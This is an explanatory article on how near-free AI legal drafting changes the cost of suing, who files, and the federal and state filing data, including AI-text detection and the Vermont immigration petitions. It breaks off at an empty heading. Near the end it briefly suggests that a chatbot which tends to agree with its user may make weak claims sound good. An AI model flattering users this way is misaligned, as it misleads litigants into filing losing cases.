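# How near-free AI legal work could change lawsuits, settlements and deterrence

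## What a lawsuit costs and how cost decides who sues

A civil lawsuit is a court case in which one party, the plaintiff, asks a judge to make another party, the defendant, pay money or change its behaviour. Lawsuits are mostly about ordinary matters such as debts, car accidents, rented flats and unpaid wages. Most disputes of this kind never reach a court. The *cost barrier* is the combination of fees, lawyers' bills, time and risk that stops a person with a claim from filing it.

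AI is now lowering part of that barrier. AI models and agents can research a legal question, draft a complaint or motion, write a demand letter and prepare papers for filing, all at little cost to the user. This *AI legal work* matters most to *self-represented* (or *pro se*) litigants, people who sue or defend without a lawyer and previously had to write every document alone. KQED reported in *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) that in two California counties, more than a third of this year's civil suits outside debt collection show signs of AI drafting.

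The high cost of suing discourages people from bringing claims (*deterring claims*), while the prospect of being sued discourages landlords, employers, drivers and others from causing harm (*deterring wrongdoing*). A change that strengthens one kind of deterrence can weaken the other. If it costs $3,500 to recover $4,000 in unpaid wages, the cost deters the worker from suing, and an employer who knows this has little to fear from not paying.

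### A case from complaint to collection

A case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, which sets out what happened, which law the defendant broke and what the plaintiff wants. The court clerk opens a docket, the running record of the case. Each event recorded there, such as a motion, a response or a judge's order, is a *docket entry*. Researchers count these entries to measure how much work a case makes for the court.

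The plaintiff pays a fee to open a case. In US federal courts, the fee is $350 plus an administrative charge, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Court Fee Schedule*. The Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, raised the administrative charge from $55 to $61 in its *Miscellaneous Fee Schedules*, so a new federal case has cost $411 since 1 December 2026. People whom a judge allows to sue as poor do not owe the administrative charge, under the U.S. Courts' *District Court Miscellaneous Fee Schedule*. Small claims in state courts can cost less than $100, according to *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, a 2025 essay by the law professor Yonathan Arbel on what cheap legal drafting may do to the courts.

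The defendant then has a few weeks to respond. They can file an answer, which admits or denies each allegation, or a *motion to dismiss*, which asks the court to end the case early because the complaint, even if true, states no valid claim. Many defendants do nothing, and the court then enters a *default judgment* for the plaintiff. Of the state-court cases in *The Landscape of Civil Litigation in State Courts*, 20% ended that way. Another 35% were dismissed, some probably because the parties had settled privately.

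If the case survives, discovery follows. Each side demands documents from the other, sends written questions, and questions witnesses under oath. The side that holds the documents usually pays to search them, so discovery can cost a large company much more than a single customer. Afterwards either side can ask for *summary judgment*, a ruling without a trial because the evidence leaves no factual dispute for a trial to resolve. Only 1% of the state cases ended in summary judgment.

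The parties can settle at any point. The *settlement range* runs from the least the plaintiff would accept to the most the defendant would pay, and both limits depend on what each side would have to spend if the case continued. This makes possible the *nuisance suit*, which a plaintiff brings, whatever its merit, because the defendant will pay to avoid the cost of answering it. A case that does not settle goes to trial. The loser may then appeal, and the winner may still have to force the loser to pay.

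Reliable figures for these costs are scarce, partly because lawyers decline to disclose what they charged. For *Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation*, Hannaford-Agor and Waters (2013) asked experienced trial lawyers how many hours each stage of a typical case takes, and applied the lawyers' hourly rates. The table gives their medians for a car-accident case, the cheapest of the six types they studied. The bills multiply median hours by median hourly rates of $275 for a senior lawyer, $175 for a junior one and $90 for a paralegal.

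| Stage | Who pays under the American rule | Median hours per side | Bill per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint, answer, early motions | Plaintiff pays the filing fee; each side pays its own lawyer | 12.5 | $2,383 |
| Discovery | Each side, including its own document searches and experts | 42 | $7,700 |
| Settlement talks | Each side | 15 | $3,255 |
| Pretrial motions, including summary judgment | Each side | 20 | $3,760 |
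| Trial | Each side; taxpayers fund the judge | 90 | $18,050 |
| After the judgment | Each side; the winner pays to collect | 16.5 | $3,090 |

Adding $5,000 for one expert witness brings the total to about $43,000 a side. The 25th and 75th percentiles were roughly $18,000 and $109,000, a wide spread for a case described as typical in the survey. An employment case came to $88,000, a contract case to $91,000 and a malpractice case to $122,000. These numbers call for some caution because the 312 lawyers who responded were among the most seasoned trial lawyers in the country, more than half of them practised in three states, and many found it hard to picture a typical case. The figures are also in 2012 dollars.

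Few lawsuits go through every stage, and those that end early cost much less. Hannaford-Agor and Waters estimate that lawyers' fees for a car-accident case that ends soon after filing range from under $1,000 to $7,350. For everyday disputes, Arbel cites an average rate of $292 an hour and total costs of $2,754 to $6,370. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that standard rates at the top US firms have passed $1,000 an hour, compared with roughly $600 at other firms.

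Plaintiffs often win little compared with what a lawsuit costs. The median judgment in *The Landscape of Civil Litigation in State Courts* was $6,000 in injury and other tort cases, $3,000 in small claims and $2,272 in contract cases. A car-accident plaintiff who paid hourly rates to the end of the case would spend seven times the median tort judgment.

Under the *American rule*, each side pays its own lawyers, win or lose, so neither recovers the cost of the hours in the table. Under the *English rule*, each side pays its lawyers as the case runs, but the loser then reimburses most of the winner's costs, from the complaint to the trial. A losing plaintiff therefore pays for its own column of work and most of the defendant's. Under either rule, a plaintiff's lawyer may work for a contingency fee, covering the cost of every stage in return for a share of any money recovered. The litigation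 funder Express Legal Funding, in *How Much Does a Lawsuit Cost?*, puts the usual share in injury cases at 25% to 40%.

Contingency fees let people with no savings sue, but only over claims large enough to interest a lawyer. Hannaford-Agor and Waters write that a contingency lawyer weighs the likely fee against the firm's investment before accepting a case. A one-third fee on a $4,000 award is $1,333, which pays for less than five hours of work at $292 an hour. The opening stage of the car-accident case alone took twelve and a half hours.

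### The filing rule

The test has a simple form. A claim's *expected value* is the chance of winning times the award, before the cost of suing comes off. A person who cares only about money sues when the expected value exceeds the cost of suing:

*chance of winning × award > cost of suing*

Suppose someone has a 60% chance of recovering $4,000, so the claim is worth $2,400 on average. If a lawyer would charge $3,500, the person does not sue, even though the claim would probably succeed. If AI replaces the lawyer, the remaining costs are a $400 filing fee and $500 worth of the person's own time, so the person sues. Someone with a 5% chance of recovering $20,000 would also sue, because that claim is worth $1,000 on average and suing costs $900.

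| | 60% chance of $4,000 | 5% chance of $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $2,400 | $1,000 |
| Net gain from suing at $3,500 | −$1,100 | −$2,500 |
| Net gain from suing at $900 | +$1,500 | +$100 |
| Lowest chance worth filing at $3,500 | 87.5% | 17.5% |
| Lowest chance worth filing at $900 | 22.5% | 4.5% |

Lower legal costs make both strong small claims and weak large ones worth bringing, because the rule compares only the price of suing with the chance of winning multiplied by the award. The last two rows show how the required chance of winning changes. At the old price, a person with a $4,000 claim needed to be nearly certain of winning, while a person with a $20,000 claim could sue with about a one-in-six chance. *Statutory damages*, fixed sums per violation that the law lets a plaintiff recover without proving actual loss, also lower the required chance, since they raise the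 award without any change in the harm.

Under the English rule, the plaintiff recovers costs after a win and pays both sides' costs after a loss. Assuming full repayment, suing is worthwhile when the claim's expected value exceeds the chance of losing times the two sides' combined costs. Suppose the defendant spends $3,500. If the plaintiff's lawyer also costs $3,500, the expected bill for the strong small claim is 40% of $7,000, or $2,800, and the claim isn't worth filing. If the plaintiff's cost falls to $900, the expected bill is 40% of $4,400, or $1,760, and the claim is worth filing. The weak claim still isn't, because its expected value is $1,000 and its expected bill is 95% of $4,400, or $4,180. On these numbers, the loser-pays rule lets in the strong claim and keeps out the weak one, which the American rule fails to do. But it deters only plaintiffs who have something to lose, and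 it also deters cautious people with good cases. English courts mostly suspend it for small claims.

The example also assumes that the person is as likely to win alone as with a lawyer. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a lawyer improves the odds, and a person can hire one, go self-represented or give up the claim. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of winning is 60% with a lawyer, who costs $3,500, and 45% alone, and that handling the case alone costs $2,000 in fees and effort before AI and $900 after. Before AI, people with claims between about $4,400 and $10,000 represent themselves. Those with smaller claims give up, and those with larger ones hire a lawyer. After AI, the range for self-representation runs from $2,000 to about $17,300. People with claims between $2,000 and about $4,400 now sue instead of giving up, which brings courts new cases. Those with claims between $10,000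 and about $17,300 now represent themselves instead of hiring a lawyer, so courts receive the same cases without one. Some people in this second group may be making a mistake, if they overrate their chances alone.

A plaintiff pays for a lawsuit in stages and can drop the case at any of them. The decision to file therefore depends on the cost of the opening stage plus whatever the plaintiff expects to spend afterwards. A plaintiff who plans to settle or quit early may care about little beyond the cost of that first stage, where most of the work is drafting.

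Companies, like individuals, weigh what they could win against the cost of suing. Arbel reports that firms that buy old consumer debts seldom sue for less than $500, and often not for less than $1,000, because smaller suits are not worth the trouble. The cost of suing therefore protects people with small debts. *Mass arbitration*, in which lawyers file thousands of individual claims against one company before private arbitrators, also depends on a low cost per claim. In a *SLAPP*, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, the plaintiff aims to silence a critic through the burden of defending the suit, and so may file a claim with an expected value near zero. A lower cost of suing makes this tactic available to people who could not previously afford it.

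### Before anyone files: naming, blaming and claiming

The filing rule applies only to people who already know they have a claim, and many people never get that far. In 1980, William Felstiner and colleagues described the earlier steps in a scheme that sociologists of law still use. A person must first perceive an injury (naming), then hold someone responsible for it rather than blame bad luck (blaming), and then demand a remedy (claiming). Felstiner and his colleagues believed that most potential disputes end in these early steps, though they had little data. Arbel gives the example of a family in Queens that hired a housekeeper at $600 a week and then paid her $300. The newspaper account described her as "stiffed", a word for bad treatment, where a lawyer would have said breach of contract.

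A chatbot can affect each of the steps. Arbel typed a tenant's problem into ChatGPT in 2024. The landlord wanted the tenant to pay for mould in the basement, and the tenant did not know what to do. The generic reply explained that keeping a home habitable is usually the landlord's job, suggested reading the lease and mentioned consulting a professional. Yet that is enough for someone who had thought of the mould as bad luck to see it as the landlord's breach and to know what to do next. To make a claim, the tenant can then ask the chatbot for a letter, a complaint or the address of the right court.

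In the legal software company Clio's 2026 survey, nearly one in four US adults had asked AI a legal question, and 46% would ask it before contacting a lawyer, according to Davies (2026) in *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*. Ebron (2026) announced in *Courtroom5 Launches ChatGPT Enterprise Plugin to Help People Facing Court* that Courtroom5, a company that serves people without lawyers, offers free guidance on civil cases inside ChatGPT in all 50 states. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models as a first guide for people with civil legal problems. The models did better at explaining the law than at sending users to local services, where they met only 30% to 50% of the criteria, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026).

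Lawyers also filter claims, since part of their job is telling clients when they have no case. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) recounts an insurer's allegations about a woman who had settled a disability claim and signed a release. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he reminded her that the release ruled that out. According to the insurer, she then turned to ChatGPT. The insurer is now suing OpenAI in federal court in Illinois. If the allegations are true, the chatbot helped her pursue a settled claim in the same way it helps people pursue neglected ones.

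About 50 million Americans have household incomes below 125% of the poverty line. They got no help or not enough help for 92% of the civil legal problems that affected them substantially, according to *The Justice Gap* (2022), a survey report by the Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money to legal aid offices. In a year, 74% of these households had at least one civil legal problem and 39% had five or more, the corporation reported in *Low-Income Americans Face Immense Justice Gap*. Legal aid offices turn away 49% of the eligible people who ask for help, according to the corporation's 2026 count in *LSC says $2 billion needed*. For the whole population, Arbel cites a 2021 estimate that about 120 million legal problems go unresolved each year, compared with roughly 100 million cases that state courts handle.

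These figures don't count lawsuits waiting to be filed. Arbel calls estimates in this field notoriously unreliable, and elsewhere in the same essay he uses 75 million instead of 120 million. The 92% measures whether people got enough legal help, and some who didn't were already in court, often as tenants or debtors being sued. Some problems reported in surveys may also be ones that no court would remedy or that a phone call would fix. Still, if one in twenty of the 120 million problems became a case, state courts would get 6 million new cases, a 6% rise in their load.

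The sociologist Rebecca Sandefur found that poor households are twice as likely as middle-income ones to do nothing about a problem. Arbel argues that AI legal work should be judged against that inaction, because many people who use a mediocre chatbot would not otherwise have had a good lawyer.

### What AI legal work can do at the end of 2026

AI models are now very good at short, well-posed legal questions. The top score on Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, was 88.6% in October 2026; Zhang and colleagues put the best score in early 2023 at about 64%. In a Stanford study, sixteen law professors wrote answers to 40 contract-law questions and then graded answers blind. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). They also flagged the AI answers as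 misleading or harmful far less often than their colleagues' answers (Scottish Legal News, *Invitation to cheat*).

AI is less reliable on longer legal work. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 413 questions of the kind a lawyer would spend hours researching. Practising attorneys wrote the questions, each with a checklist of what a correct answer must contain. An answer passed only if it met every item and every source it cited was real and on point. The best of thirteen models released between February and June 2026 passed 42.9% of the time, at about $3 a question. It also earned 85% of the available partial credit, so a typical failure was a mostly right answer with a missing statute or a wrong exception. In 4.3% of all runs, the legal answer was complete and failed only because of a bad citation. Family law, where many people have no lawyer, was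 the weakest area, with an average pass rate of 14.9%. Without search tools, as when someone uses a chatbot with web search switched off, the best model passed just 8.7% of the time.

The tools have improved quickly. Zhang and colleagues report that the best pass rate on the research test had reached 55% by October. On a harder test of whole client matters, from the legal AI company Harvey, the best rate rose from about 7% in May to 25% in October. Judgments about what the tools cannot do are therefore likely to become outdated.

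Garfield AI, a British law firm built around AI, won a trial in June 2026 for a client who paid less than $1,000, with no lawyer overseeing the pre-trial work, according to *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (Robbie, 2026). The other side had a solicitor and a barrister, according to *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first* (Australasian Lawyer, 2026). This is a single case that made the news, so it may not be typical.

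AI models' scores on legal benchmarks probably overstate the quality of the help a self-represented person gets from them. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, treat published scores as an upper bound because benchmark questions come from experts who have already picked out the relevant facts. Real users tell long stories in which the important date is hard to find, leave out the email that would lose them the case and bring in folk beliefs about the law. Lawyers use the first interview largely to fix these problems, which a chatbot leaves in place if it answers the question as typed.

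### The costs that remain

Drafting and research have become cheap, but they make up less of a full lawsuit than people discussing AI tend to assume. In the car-accident survey, the opening stage and pretrial motions, which involve the most paperwork, took 32.5 of 196 hours, while trial took 90. Discovery also includes a good deal of document work, so AI could take over more than those 32.5 hours. AI has cut the cost of starting a case the most.

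Even if drafting took no time, a plaintiff would still have to pay the $411 federal filing fee, so a $4,000 claim would need at least a 10% chance of winning to be worth filing. A $20,000 claim would need at least a 2% chance.

Cases will also still need evidence, and someone has to find the photographs, the payslips and the witness. An expert witness cost $2,500 to $7,500 in the 2012 survey, and a model cannot examine a damaged spine or testify that a repair was negligent. Abramowicz, a law professor, asks in *Law's Cost Disease* whether law will get cheaper the way manufactured goods have. He compares trials with live witnesses to classroom teaching, which has resisted automation because people want it in person. Models are also weaker at courtroom work. In *LegalWorld* (2026), a simulation in which AI agents take cases from consultation through trial and appeal, all six models tested scored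 lower on advocacy than on drafting. Most people who file with a chatbot's help will have to speak for themselves in court, and may lose a day's pay to do it.

It is easy to underestimate the time a lawsuit takes. The $500 in the worked example might cover 25 hours of the plaintiff's time at $20 an hour, which is plenty for an uncontested small claim but far too little if the defendant's lawyers send boxes of documents. Filing a complaint commits the plaintiff to the rest of the procedure, and the cost of that procedure does not fall as fast as the cost of preparing the complaint.

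The risk of sanctions also affects whether a claim is worth filing. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026), lawyers for mortgage servicers, the companies that collect home-loan payments, describe self-represented suits full of invented citations and long-discredited arguments. Judges can fine people for such filings. In the example, a 2% chance of a $5,000 fine would cancel the weak claim's $100 net gain, while the strong claim would still be well worth filing. Sanctions therefore deter weak claims more than strong ones, provided that plaintiffs know about them when they decide whether to file.

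A plaintiff who wins may still not get paid, because the defendant may have no money or may hide it. Enforcing a judgment takes more filings and fees, and sometimes another lawyer. The award in the filing rule should therefore be the amount the plaintiff can expect to collect. If the defendant pays only half the time, the value of the 60% claim falls from $2,400 to $1,200, which still covers the $900 cost. The 5% claim falls to $500, which does not, so a plaintiff who did the calculation would not file it.

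## Who is filing with AI, and what the records show

Under the filing rule, cheaper drafting should bring more cases from people without lawyers, and US federal courts have received more of them. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) analysed more than 4.5 million civil cases going back to 2005. For most of that period, about 11% of cases had a self-represented party. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, 16.8% did.

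It is harder to establish whether AI caused the rise. Court records have no field showing whether a case was drafted with AI, so researchers have to infer AI use from the timing of the rise, the kinds of case involved and the wording of the complaints.

### The rise in federal filings

Shah and Levy used yearly tables from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts and a database of individual cases from the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency. They excluded prisoners, who file under different rules and for different reasons. They also excluded mass litigation, such as thousands of suits over one faulty product, because it can outnumber all other filings. One Florida district received 196,000 self-represented filings in 2020, more than 1,400 times its usual number.

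| | Before AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-represented cases per fiscal year | 23,210 (average, 2005–2022) | 27,370 | 31,478 | 41,490 |
| Share of all cases, yearly court tables | about 11% | 11.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Share of all cases, case-level database | about 14% | 14.9% | 17.1% | 19.9% |

The two sources report different levels for the share, but in both it rose by between five and six percentage points from 2022 to 2025. People without lawyers filed 18,280 more cases in 2025 than the earlier average. Those cases made up 59% of the growth in civil filings, although people without lawyers bring only about a sixth of all cases.

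Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs. Cases in which only the plaintiff had no lawyer averaged 19,705 a year from 2015 to 2022 and reached 39,167 in 2025. Cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Only plaintiffs choose whether to go to court, so a drop in the cost of filing should affect them first.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found almost the same rise in 2.8 million filings from fiscal years 2008 to 2025. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.33% of cases before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and 16.94% after. Their share grew by 0.08 percentage points a year before the release and 3.0 points a year after it. Cohen-Sasson also fitted an interrupted time-series model, which extends the old trend forward and measures how far the new figures depart from it. The share jumped by 1.1 points at the release, which is small enough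 to be chance. The change in growth was much clearer. Growth sped up by 0.73 points a quarter, and by late 2025 the share was about eight points above the old trend. Adjusting for the pandemic made almost no difference. One would expect a gradual climb like this from a tool that people take up over several years.

In the previous section's worked example, two groups turned to AI: people who would otherwise have given up their claims and people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer. Filing counts suggest that the first group is larger. In an average quarter after ChatGPT's release, self-represented plaintiffs filed 2,271 more cases than before, while plaintiffs with lawyers filed 1,017 fewer. Even if all 1,017 of those cases had become self-represented ones, switching would explain less than half of the increase. Switching could be more common than this if cases with lawyers would otherwise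 have increased.

After 2022 the share of cases with a self-represented party rose sharply in the federal case categories that Shah and Levy classed as "simple" and barely moved in those they classed as "complex". They sorted 86 categories by how often people went without a lawyer before 2022, reasoning that a high share means people can manage that kind of case alone, and called the upper half simple and the lower half complex. Before 2022, 51% of general civil rights cases and 31% of foreclosures, both in the simple half, had a self-represented party, compared with 3% of patent cases in the complex half. The courts publish fill-in complaint templates for categories that make up 63% of simple cases and none of the complex ones.

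That contrast is weaker evidence of AI's effect than it looks, because any general push towards self-representation adds the most cases where self-representation was already common. Docket entries per court equal cases per court multiplied by entries per case, so the growth in cases can be estimated from the docket figures. In simple categories, entries per court rose 179% and entries per case rose 48%, which implies about 88% more cases. In complex categories, entries per court rose 82% and entries per case hardly changed, which implies about 80% more cases. In percentage terms, self-represented cases grew almost as fast in complex categories as in simple ones.

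Cohen-Sasson's narrower categories fit the AI explanation better. The self-represented share rose by 8.3 points in Other Statutory, which covers suits under various federal laws, and by 7.4 points in civil rights. It rose by only 0.1 points in intellectual property, where plaintiffs need technical expertise. The share fell in immigration and Social Security cases, although Shah and Levy list both fields among those with the largest increases. Both can be true only if the number of cases brought with lawyers in those fields grew even faster.

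The rise was also national. In all but six states, self-represented filings were higher in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022. A local cause, such as one court's new rules or one law school's clinic, could not explain a rise this widespread.

### Busier cases with similar endings

Shah and Levy matched 46 million docket entries to the cases, drawn from 54 of the 94 federal districts. Those 54 districts handle about 80% of self-represented filings. Before AI, a self-represented case averaged 16.9 entries in its first 180 days. In the second quarter of 2025 it averaged 23.3, a 38% rise. The average also rose in cases where both sides had lawyers, from 18.2 entries to 22.5. Because the number of self-represented cases grew too, their total entries in an average court were 158% above the earlier level. Most of this increase came in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

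Outcomes are harder to compare over time because some recent cases are still open. Suppose half of all cases take six months and half take 18. Cases from several years ago took 12 months on average. Among cases filed eight months before the data end, only the six-month ones have finished, so the average for finished cases is six months and courts seem twice as fast. The same problem distorts win and dismissal rates if some outcomes come sooner than others.

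Shah and Levy's data stopped on 31 December 2025. They dropped every case that was less than 180 days old on that date and asked what happened to the rest in their first 180 days:

*share resolved = cases that ended within 180 days of filing ÷ all cases filed at least 180 days before the data stop*

Every case in the calculation has therefore had the same time to finish, but the method gives no information about cases that take longer. Shah and Levy repeated it with windows of 90, 270 and 365 days and found similar trends. Longer windows capture more of the slow cases but leave out more of the recent ones.

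After this correction, courts resolved self-represented cases at the same speed as from 2015 to 2019. The number that ended within 180 days rose from about 2,000 a quarter to more than 4,000. The mix of outcomes changed little. Judges dismissed 60% of these cases before AI and 63% after. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, losses by judgment fell from 19% to 13%, and self-represented litigants won less than 1% of the time in both periods.

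A stable mix is a little surprising, since one would expect cheaper filing to draw in weaker claims and judges to dismiss a larger share. AI may also be bringing in strong small claims, like the $4,000 wage claim in the filing example. The 180-day window may also leave out some weak cases. If AI helps a weak case survive its first months, the case is still open when the window closes and appears in none of the outcome figures.

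### How much of the drafting is AI

The evidence so far doesn't rule out causes other than AI for people going to court, so Shah and Levy tested the text of the complaints. For each year from 2019 to 2026, they drew 200 complaints at random from CourtListener, a free archive of court documents, and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. It then flagged 1% of the 2023 sample, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. Because each sample has only 200 complaints, the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 24%. The sample includes lawyers' complaints and leans towards them, because the archive gets its documents from lawyers, journalists and researchers who use its browser extension. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, the true share across all complaints is higher.

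Cohen-Sasson studied 12,842 complaints, all from self-represented plaintiffs, in the civil rights and Other Statutory categories. The study used three features that other researchers have linked to AI prose, rather than a commercial detector: sentences of even length, words that chatbots use unusually often, and a varied vocabulary. Cohen-Sasson ranked each complaint on each feature and flagged those whose average rank was above the 75th percentile. Some people write this way without AI, so the relevant figure is the increase in the share of complaints flagged after ChatGPT's release. That share rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely and by 4.3 points among those on standard court forms, which leave less room for prose.

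Moving the cut-off up or down gave figures between 10.3 and 15.4 instead of 13.9. A more persuasive finding is that the three features appeared together in the same complaint 1.3 times as often as chance would predict before ChatGPT, and 2.6 times as often afterwards. Cohen-Sasson also reports that the flagging rate closely followed ChatGPT's user numbers, but that is weaker evidence, since almost any two things that rose steadily over these three years would correlate.

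The most thorough work on detecting AI-written filings concerns state courts, which hear over 90% of American lawsuits. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) summarises the paper *Detection Objection*, in which researchers at two Stanford centres analysed complaints from four of these courts. When they ran one detector on a single set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, it flagged between 10% and 98% of them, depending on its settings.

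A detector gives each text a score, and the researcher chooses the cut-off for counting it as AI-written. That choice is especially important for legal writing because lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and repeat stock passages. Human and AI complaints therefore get similar scores, and a small change in the cut-off reclassifies many documents. Commercial detectors may also have been trained on little legal writing.

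Studies also use the same detector in different ways. Shah and Levy counted a complaint if Pangram gave any positive probability that it contained AI text. *IdeaLens* (2026), a study of AI-written documents, counted a text only if the share Pangram 4 classified as AI-written, plus half the share it classified as AI-assisted, came to at least 50%. A complaint with one AI-written paragraph would count under the first rule but not under the second. Detectors can also do poorly on specialist text. In tests for *SnapJudge* (2026), Pangram 4 caught only 32% of AI-written mathematical proofs.

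To find filings that AI had certainly helped to write, the Stanford researchers used legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of cases in which judges caught parties citing court decisions that do not exist. They combined these filings with comparison documents in a test set called PhantomDocket. They then estimated what share of new complaints looked more like the filings with invented citations than like complaints from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara, that share rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. Among self-represented people there, it rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, while about a third of lawyers' complaints showed signs of AI, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026).

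These estimates are probably low. People who submit invented citations usually haven't checked the draft, so the method is best at finding unedited AI text and may miss a careful user's work. But Santa Clara County is in Silicon Valley, so 72% may be well above the figure for courts elsewhere.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critique of Shah and Levy, raises several objections to using detectors at all. Other researchers have found that detectors wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers more often than writing by others, and that paraphrasing cut one detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. Detectors that miss paraphrased text make the estimates too low, while wrongly flagged human writing would make them too high. But the same false alarms would have occurred before 2023, when Pangram flagged one complaint in 800, and Cohen-Sasson subtracts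 a baseline taken from self-represented complaints filed before ChatGPT. False alarms could explain the rise only if the people writing complaints had changed a great deal, so the upward trend is much more certain than any single percentage.

Invented citations can reveal AI use without detection software. One public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving them, 1,264 of them from 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on how AI handles missing legal authority. The tracker misses all AI-drafted filings whose citations were real, and any invented citations that nobody noticed.

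Even on low estimates of the increase, detected AI drafting is too rare to explain all of it. If the total number of civil rights cases had stayed the same, the rise in the self-represented share would mean that about a fifth of today's self-represented cases are additional. For Other Statutory cases, the figure is about two-fifths. The increase Cohen-Sasson detected, across forms and freely written complaints, is 9.8 points. Some of the gap must be AI use that leaves no trace, such as asking a chatbot whether a case is worth bringing and then filling in a form by hand. The rest could have other causes. In 2024, when the federal share had already risen by about three points, only 19% of self-represented complaints in Santa Clara showed signs of AI.

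### Why the two studies disagree about outcomes

Shah and Levy found that outcomes had hardly changed. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints flagged for signs of AI did worse than others. Among finished cases, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the unflagged ones. About 48% of flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39% of the others. The flagged complaints did worse even though they looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.4. The win rates, 6.4% for flagged cases and 8.4% for the others, are too uncertain to use, because only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment for either side and plaintiffs won three of them.

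Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. Shah and Levy compare all self-represented cases before AI with all of them afterwards, while Cohen-Sasson compares two groups from the same years. If about 14% of complaints are AI-drafted and judges dismiss them 7.5 points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only one point, compared with the three-point rise Shah and Levy found. A real disadvantage for AI-drafted complaints could therefore easily go unnoticed in the national totals.

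The two studies also treat unfinished cases differently, which could affect Cohen-Sasson's result. That study's outcome figures include every case that had finished, however long it took. Suppose that judges dismiss half of each year's cases, and that dismissed cases end after four months and all others after 16. Dismissals would then make up half of the finished cases filed two years ago, but all of the finished cases filed six months ago. Flagged complaints are more common in recent quarters, so a larger share of their finished cases would be dismissals even if AI had no effect. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many recent cases are still open. Comparing flagged and unflagged complaints from the same quarter, over the same number of days, would show how much of the 7.5-point gap remains.

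Errors in the flagging push the comparison in the other direction, making the two groups look more alike than they are. Flagged complaints made up 17.5% of the finished cases, but flagging is only 13.9 points above the pre-ChatGPT baseline, so perhaps one flagged complaint in five was written without AI. Some unflagged plaintiffs will also have used AI without leaving signs of it.

Cohen-Sasson suggests three plausible reasons for the gap, if it is real, and notes that the data cannot separate them. A federal complaint has to contain facts that make the claim plausible, and a chatbot supplies legal phrasing more easily than facts only the plaintiff knows. People may also file weaker cases because filing is easier, or because a chatbot that tends to agree with its user has made a poor claim sound good. The remedy depends on the cause, since a chatbot that asked better questions would help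 a plaintiff who left out facts but not one with a hopeless claim.

The higher dismissal rate may also reflect who is filing. Of the flagged complaints, 79.4% came from plaintiffs whose names had not appeared before in Cohen-Sasson's sample, compared with 70.2% of the others. The sample covers only two case categories from 2018 onwards, so some of these people may have sued before in other courts or over other matters. Still, the result counts against the idea that AI mainly helps a few habitual litigants file more. In a preliminary check of plaintiffs' last names, Shah and Levy also found that existing filers had increased their filings only slightly compared with the number of new filers.

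Most of the new plaintiffs are not among the poorest. Courts waive the filing fee for people who declare that they cannot afford it, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% after. Given the filing counts, this implies that fee-waiver cases grew by about 31% and paying cases by about 72%. The largest growth was therefore among people who could afford the fee but not a lawyer.

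### A shared recipe in Vermont

The clearest example of AI changing who sues comes from the federal court in Vermont (Shah and Levy, appendix). Self-represented people used to file about 45 cases a year there. They filed 307 in fiscal year 2023, 1,121 in 2024 and 1,018 in 2025. Nearly all the new cases came from immigrants whose applications had been stuck for a long time, sometimes two years or more. They sued the director of U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services for a writ of mandamus, an order that makes an official perform a duty, in this case deciding the application.

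Few of these people had any connection to Vermont. The court was small and moved quickly, and the rules on where to sue the director were loose enough to let them file there. From 2023, online groups for immigration applicants circulated instructions for filing there with AI's help. In one widely shared Reddit guide, a user who admitted to knowing "nothing about law" described asking Microsoft Copilot to write the petition, then paying a lawyer on the freelance site Fiverr $150 to correct it. The guide also listed the officials to name as defendants. It dates from December 2024, after the peak year, so it shows how the method worked but cannot have started the surge.

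These cases suited a chatbot unusually well. The applicants all had the same claim, and the important facts were a few dates. They wanted a decision rather than money, so nobody needed an expert witness or had to collect a judgment. The online groups had already solved the problems that drafting alone doesn't solve, such as which court to choose and whom to sue. Others could then copy the method for a filing fee and a $150 review.

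The episode does not show that AI was necessary. People could have shared a fill-in petition without a chatbot, and part of what spread was the knowledge that such a suit was possible, which is the "naming" and "claiming" described in the previous section. The episode also accounts for little of the national trend. Vermont's additional cases equal about 5% of the national increase, and leaving the state out lowers the 2025 self-represented share from 19.9% to 19.6%.

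### Explanations other than AI

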